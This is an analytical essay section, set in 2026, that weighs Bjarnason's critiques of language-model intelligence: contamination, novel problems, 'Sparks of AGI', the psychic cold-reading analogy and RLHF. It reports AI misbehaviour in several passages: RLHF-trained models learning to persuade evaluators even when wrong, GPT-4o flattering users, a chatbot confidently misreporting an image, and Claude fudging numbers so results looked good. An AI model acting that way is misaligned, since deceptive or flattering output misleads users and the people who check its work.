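This is better support for Bjarnason than anything he cited in 2023, because it shows how a score can rise on unseen questions without much general improvement. Companies don't publish the training data of the leading models, so outsiders can't check how far the finding applies to them. But Spiesberger and colleagues call recent gains "confounded (and so partially shallow)", not "illusory", and warn against reading the paper as a debunking. In a counterexample from their own data, Olmo3's ZebraLogic score rose from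 18% to 28.4% in a training stage with no copies of the puzzles, then only to 32.9% in the stage that had them.

### New problems in 2026

Bjarnason doesn't define "genuinely new". It could mean a familiar calculation under changed conditions or a theorem that nobody has proved. The references on his card about how unusual tactics defeat AI include Marines who evaded a security camera by hiding in a cardboard box and a man who beat a Go program. Neither system was a language model.

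In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested the milder kind of novelty with 50 research calculations collected from physicists. As far as they knew, the answers were not publicly available. Each calculation would typically take an expert in the right specialty up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web search and the ability to run code, and 46 without web search.

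Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems because solving them means applying known techniques to a new case. One required redoing a published calculation about five-dimensional black holes in four dimensions. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, made the mistake Bjarnason would predict and used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, but GPT-6 Astra got the right answer.

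Memory clearly helped, since the models did almost as well offline on problems that depend on formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues also can't rule out leaks, because some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their own problems. But in several cases where GPT-6 Astra's answer differed from the expert's, the expert turned out to be wrong, so the model can't have copied those answers from a leaked copy of the expert's key.

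Models vary a lot in how well they handle changed conditions. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models 63 problems on published results in theoretical physics and 43 that altered the theory's conditions. Scores ranged from 49% to 68% on the published results, and from 19% to 74% on the altered problems when the models had no outside material.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is less like a textbook. It puts the model in small game-like environments without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup, a result covered in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Scores depend heavily on the setup. By ARC Prize's figures from that month,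 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one.

On OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says the earlier GPT-6 Astra learned to solve unfamiliar environments more efficiently. He may well be right, but eight months is also long enough for developers to train models on similar games. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) compare this kind of training to coaching a high school student for the SAT. Given the murder mystery experiment, a high score on unseen items from a well-known benchmark does not rule out such training.

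Open problems in mathematics are a stronger test, because they have no known answer that could leak into the training data. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives, so a fast algorithm for doing this is unlikely to exist. Experts were still working on the conjecture at the time. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists had rushed to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumors of an AI proof.

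Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, looked at the proof that evening. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code is a way of writing information with so much redundancy that a checker can test it by reading only a few places. Moshkovitz said the new code was neither the long code nor the short code, which researchers already knew. She also found the paper horribly written, with irrelevant citations and appeals to earlier work that didn't explain how they got around known impossibility results. But the proof checker Lean has verified the argument.

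Fodor objects that mathematics benchmarks usually grade only the final number, which a model might reach by a superficial route. That objection doesn't apply to formal proofs, because they have to be valid at every step.

Another result from the same day is even harder to explain as replay of training data. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation given access to the right classical information. OpenAI's models proved that it could. Most researchers had expected the opposite, so a system that only repeated the field's opinions would have said that it couldn't. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports the news, though many readers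 missed the sarcasm in its title.

These proofs recombine existing mathematics, as Bjarnason could point out, but so do human proofs, and his prediction was about what models would be able to handle. It was a reasonable guess about GPT-4, given how that model did on new Codeforces problems, but it is false of language models in general.

He would find more support in how models handle ordinary research work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Narayanan and Kapoor warned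 of such a gap in 2023, arguing that benchmark scores are weak evidence of how well models do real work.

Contamination probably isn't the main reason for these failures. A model working on a proof can test its attempts with a checker and discard the ones that fail, but no program can tell it whether a research idea is interesting. Chandra and colleagues similarly find that models lack physicists' "taste" in problems and are poor at switching to a simpler question when the first is too hard. They know of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an AI working alone.

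## "Sparks of AGI" and the argument that users supply the intelligence

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper about an early version of the model. They called its performance "strikingly close to human-level" in fields including mathematics, medicine and law, and wrote that it could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI (quoted in Fox Business, *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*). Bjarnason responded that May by attacking the standard of evidence behind such claims, and in July he published a theory of why so many people found them convincing.

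### Unicorns, eggs and arithmetic

"Sparks of AGI" uses a definition of intelligence that 52 psychologists signed in 1994, a very general mental ability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience. In an interview that month on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck said more informally that intelligence is very hard to define but "we recognize it when we see it".

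Bubeck's team devised new tasks because he thought the existing benchmarks were no longer very informative, since the team didn't know what GPT-4 had been trained on. Google had hidden an identifying code in one large set of tests so that people could tell whether a model had seen it, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck was therefore about as suspicious of benchmark scores as Bjarnason was. He was also wary of exams written for people. GPT-4 outscored every human user of a website that offers mock Amazon programming interviews, but he thought it misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire it, because interviewers take for granted that a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, and GPT-4 would not.

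Bubeck was won over when he asked GPT-4 for a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical papers, and it wrote code for an abstract but recognizable one. He was "pretty sure" that nobody had ever put a TikZ unicorn online. The researchers then deleted the code for the horn and asked the model to make the drawing a unicorn again, which it did, according to Deccan Herald's *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprinted New York Times report. They also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested spreading the eggs over the book in three rows, laying the laptop on top, and finishing with the bottle and the nail.

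These are better tests of reasoning than a bar exam because the combinations are so odd. But nobody outside OpenAI could search the training data for unicorns, and readers have to decide for themselves whether the stacking answer sounds sensible.

Bubeck conceded that GPT-4 had serious limits, because it wrote one token after another and couldn't plan ahead. He would give it a short calculation and ask which digit to change to get a different total. For example, 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 is 588, and changing the 7 in the first product to a 9 makes it 594. A person finds this by trying out digits. GPT-4 picked one more or less at random, then produced text that supported the mistake, because the wrong answer was now part of the text it was continuing. The paper's own definition of intelligence includes planning, so it was right to call GPT-4 "incomplete".

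The other limit was that GPT-4 couldn't prove theorems that people didn't know how to prove. Bubeck said that proving one would be a "very clean and clear demonstration", and imagined a future GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. Much later models have proved theorems that people hadn't known how to prove, with the machine-checked proofs of 2026.

### Cold fusion and closed models

Bjarnason cites the *Sparks* paper in two footnotes to the "bird brains" essay, but he doesn't discuss any of its tests there or in the "snake oil" essay. When Bjarnason (2023) announced the "snake oil" essay on 5 May, he warned readers to be "very careful about trusting the claims of the AI industry". He instead attacks the way companies make such claims. He writes that the last time anyone claimed so much on so little evidence, "the men in the white coats" were promising room-temperature fusion, and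 he quotes Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

In the "snake oil" essay, Bjarnason asks three questions about OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4: whether outsiders can see the training data, whether they can have full access to the model, and whether anyone peer-reviewed the tests. His answer to each is no, and the answers are the same for Microsoft's "Sparks of AGI" paper.

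He cites Marcus on the point about access. Marcus called the paper a press release "masquerading as science". He wouldn't expect Coca-Cola to publish its formula, but he wouldn't give the company scientific credit for it either. Marcus's most damaging point was that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training data, so a puzzle might no longer be new to the model once somebody had tried it. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University accused big companies of passing off "PR pitches" as research papers. He pointed out that Bubeck's team had described their own approach as subjective and informal. Nobody could repeat the team's tests exactly, because the public version of GPT-4 was, according to Microsoft, less powerful than the one they had used.

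These are good objections to the paper, but they also apply to Bjarnason's own argument. If outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4 had seen a similar drawing, neither Microsoft nor Bjarnason can show whether it worked out how to draw the unicorn. He is also inconsistent about peer review, since his evidence that ChatGPT changes its answers when the wording changes comes from a study by Jang and Lukasiewicz that he cites as a preprint.

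The comparison with cold fusion doesn't fit very well. Cold fusion failed because other laboratories couldn't reproduce the result, whereas anyone with a subscription could soon give GPT-4 their own puzzles and see it solve some of them. Outsiders couldn't check Microsoft's explanation of the results, but that is a lesser problem. Bjarnason also makes the claim sound more extraordinary than it was when he writes of "a new form of life". Microsoft's researchers claimed that the model had a kind of intelligence, not that it was alive or sentient.

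Replying to the "snake oil" essay, Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, agreed with Bjarnason about corporate research, which Downes called more a world of "illusion and trade secrets" than genuine science. But he said much of the actual work comes from scientists with open data and reproducible results, some of whom "work down the hall from me". This is a fair defence of the field, and the later study of Olmo3's open training data supports it, but it hardly applies to GPT-4.

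### The psychic's con

In the "bird brains" essay, Bjarnason explains why people believe in machine intelligence by first describing how they read. He argues that the words on a page, even in Agatha Christie's *Murder on the Orient Express*, contain no thoughts, and that readers build the meaning out of their own memories and imagination. "When ChatGPT demonstrates intelligence, that comes from us", he writes, and he compares the experience to seeing a face in a power outlet. Drawing on research on anthropomorphism, he adds that people are more prone to this when they are lonely or need to deal with something effectively.

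Readers supply much of the meaning they find in a text, even in Agatha Christie's novels, whose plots Christie had worked out. Their contribution therefore doesn't settle whether any reasoning went into producing the text.

Bjarnason offers a more specific theory in "The LLMentalist Effect", from July 2023, which compares chatbots to psychics who use cold reading, a technique for seeming to know a stranger by making likely guesses and building on the reactions. Cold reading exploits subjective validation, the tendency to judge a statement accurate because it feels personally meaningful. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students what he said were individual personality profiles, but they all received the same text, taken largely from an astrology book. On average they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. People now call such lines Forer or Barnum statements, and Bjarnason gives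 the example "you tend to be hard on yourself".

Psychics also use a trick called the vanishing negative. After asking "you don't play the piano?", the psychic can answer a no with "didn't think so" and a yes with "that's what I thought". In shotgunning, the psychic makes many quick guesses and the listener remembers only the correct ones.

Bjarnason describes the con in six steps, with a chatbot equivalent for each:

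1. The audience selects itself. Sceptics seldom buy tickets to see a psychic, and people who doubt AI seldom spend hours with a chatbot.
2. Publicity sets the scene. The psychic's audience has learned that spirits are hard to hear, and the chatbot's users have learned that it's "early days" and that models "hallucinate", so both groups forgive mistakes.
3. The field narrows. A psychic aims a remark at a row of seats and watches who reacts. A chatbot user types a prompt, and most users take the answer and leave, but a few start a conversation.
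4. Those few test the chatbot on themselves. Its replies seem to be about them and their problem, though Bjarnason thinks they are only what usually follows text of that kind.
5. The loop begins. Each new question brings another plausible reply, and the user does the work of finding it meaningful.
6. The user comes away sure that the chatbot thinks, and tells other people.

Bjarnason believes intelligence does not protect people from being fooled, because clever people are good at inventing explanations for what they think they saw. In 2023 he thought the AI companies had created this effect by accident and fooled themselves, like an astrologer he quotes who had miscast a horoscope and still got a delighted response. By May 2026 he was less charitable. In his post on whether his views had hardened, he wrote that the technology "seemingly deliberately" plays on human weaknesses, and listed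 "deceptive design" first among its faults.

Marcus called the comparison "both damning and correct", but his post adds no evidence for it. Bjarnason argues mostly from resemblance. He thought enthusiasts sounded like people who had been to a psychic, and he got the idea from a blog post by Terence Eden about Forer statements in chatbot replies. He never counts how often such statements appear in real conversations.

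Researchers can fool themselves too. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, responded to a widely shared finding that one can read the coordinates of places from a language model's internal activity. They fed noisy coordinates and random numbers into a small, untrained network and could still recover a rough map. Finding a map inside a model is therefore poor evidence of understanding. Their point has less force when researchers change the internal activity and the answer changes too, as happened when Anthropic's researchers swapped Texas for California.

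### Rewarding answers that sound right

Bjarnason's fifth step depends on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for turning a raw language model into a chatbot. OpenAI described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People first write examples of good answers, and the developers train the model to imitate them. People then rank several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, and the developers use those rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the reward model a "surrogate for human feedback". Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

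In the usual version, the scores *r* of two answers A and B give the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the rankings as well as possible. The formula doesn't include truth, so a true answer gets a higher score only to the extent that people tend to prefer true answers.

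Bjarnason conjectures that the raters mostly can't tell whether an answer is accurate. He writes that they are badly paid, rarely know the subject and don't have time to check facts, so they must be going by tone and sentence structure. In his account, the reward model then learns to reward answers that sound accurate, and the chatbot learns to produce validation statements. He words this cautiously ("likely", "I think") and infers it from how RLHF works. The essay's references cover psychics and the psychology behind them, and none are about RLHF.

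Some of the evidence goes against him. Raters may not know an answer, but checking one is easier than writing it, as *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out. OpenAI's researchers reported that their models became more truthful after RLHF. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that it improved Anthropic's models on almost all language evaluations. (OpenAI's best-known result, that people preferred a small model with RLHF to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, wouldn't trouble Bjarnason, since people might prefer whatever sounds better.)

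*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is closer to his conjecture. It compared ordinary RLHF, whose reward is imperfect, with training on an "oracle" reward that depended on whether the answer was correct. With the oracle, the models got more answers right, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On reading questions, people often marked themselves unsure, because nothing had trained the model to explain its answers convincingly. Ordinary RLHF raised approval much more, but people also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers. The researchers concluded that the imperfect reward teaches models to "persuade evaluators even when they are wrong".

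A commercial example followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. The company later said that a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed to the flattery.

Bjarnason was right that RLHF can reward answers for sounding right, but his further claim that it produces the kind of statements psychics make doesn't follow. A Forer statement persuades because it fits nearly everybody, while a wrong but convincing program is written for one particular task. His theory is also hard to reconcile with the *Sparks* paper. He evidently had that paper in mind, since the user in his sixth step exclaims that the chatbot has "sparks of general intelligence". But Bubeck's team tested GPT-4 before OpenAI had finished fine-tuning it, so the finished chatbot's training can't be what convinced them.

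### Answers that don't depend on the reader

Forer's experiment suggests that researchers could easily test Bjarnason's claim that a chatbot's replies are "statistically generic" by giving each user the reply meant for somebody else. Forer's students would have been just as satisfied after such a swap, because they all had the same text. A programmer who received the code for another person's task would notice at once, because it would fail the tests.

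Subjective validation can explain why someone finds a chatbot wise or sympathetic, but it can't make a program run or affect whether Lean, a proof checker, accepts a proof. Bubeck's unicorn is an intermediate case. Anyone can see that the drawing has a horn, but Bubeck himself inferred that GPT-4 "really understood something", and Bjarnason's essay describes that inference quite well.

*A psychic's con*, a December 2025 post on Freethought Blogs, makes a similar objection from experience. The blogger was getting poor results polishing a Japanese short-sword blade, and ChatGPT told him that the stones he had learned to use on another steel were wrong for this one. An expert he phoned the next day agreed, and the pattern in the steel later appeared as ChatGPT had predicted. ChatGPT also gave him "exactly the right commands" for dividing an object in a 3D modelling program. He found such advice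 "weirdly specific" and nothing like the vanishing negatives in Bjarnason's essay.

The blogger also complains that Bjarnason never defines intelligence and offers only two explanations for why the models seem intelligent: either the industry has accidentally invented a new kind of mind, or the intelligence is in the user's head. He suggests a third, that engineers deliberately imitated parts of how minds work and partly succeeded. The criticism is fair, because a model could reason about some things without being a mind in any fuller sense.

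His post also supports Bjarnason's argument in a way he didn't intend. He has ChatGPT describe him and calls the result "brutal. And true", much as Forer's students rated a generic personality description as accurate.

One of his readers tells a less flattering story in the comments. He had asked for a picture of a dragon flying to the right, and it came out facing left. When he asked which way it was facing, the chatbot answered that it was facing right. It corrected its answer only after he told it to extend a line from the dragon's eye through its snout and say which edge of the picture the line would reach. He could see the error, but someone asking about an unfamiliar subject would have had only the chatbot's confident answer to go on.

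### Trying it for yourself

In 2025 Bjarnason extended the argument from conversations to productivity in an essay titled "Trusting your own judgement on 'AI' is a huge risk". Its central comparison puts AI alongside homeopathy, naturopathy and psychic cons because they all exploit biases in the human mind (quoted in Downes, 2025). After receiving more replies than he could handle, Bjarnason condensed the essay into four points. He compares generative models to drugs, whose results vary so much from person to person that nobody can learn their overall effect by taking them. He also thinks that people in tech only half-understand the models and rely on the opinions of colleagues and bosses, who are probably wrong too, which leads to "a homeopathic superstition" about productivity.

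Some evidence supports the part about personal experience. Altmeyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did better at a task when they wrongly believed that an AI was helping them, even if the researchers had described the AI negatively. In *I Think You Might Be Fooling Yourself With AI*, Louwrentius reports a study in which programmers felt faster with AI tools but were actually about 19% slower. That figure applies to those programmers and the tools of 2025, so it doesn't show whether today's models would slow anyone down, but the study shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed.

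The comparison with drugs doesn't support Bjarnason's advice to hold off until the bubble bursts. Because patients are poor judges of medicines, doctors run controlled trials rather than refuse all medicines. Measuring the programmers' times likewise revealed their slowdown. Downes accepts that anyone can be fooled and recalls overpaying for a camera lens in the Canary Islands, but he answers that "we can't live our lives that way".

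*Confirmation Bias* (2026), a set of slides hosted by Stockholm University's physics department, links to Bjarnason's essay under the heading "LLMs are cognition hazards" and extends its warning to physicists' use of LLMs for code and mathematics. The slides cite the physicist Schwartz, who used Claude as a kind of graduate student and found, by checking its work, that it fudged numbers to make results look good. A researcher who liked the results and didn't check them would have been fooled in much the way Bjarnason describes, even though the numbers could be checked.
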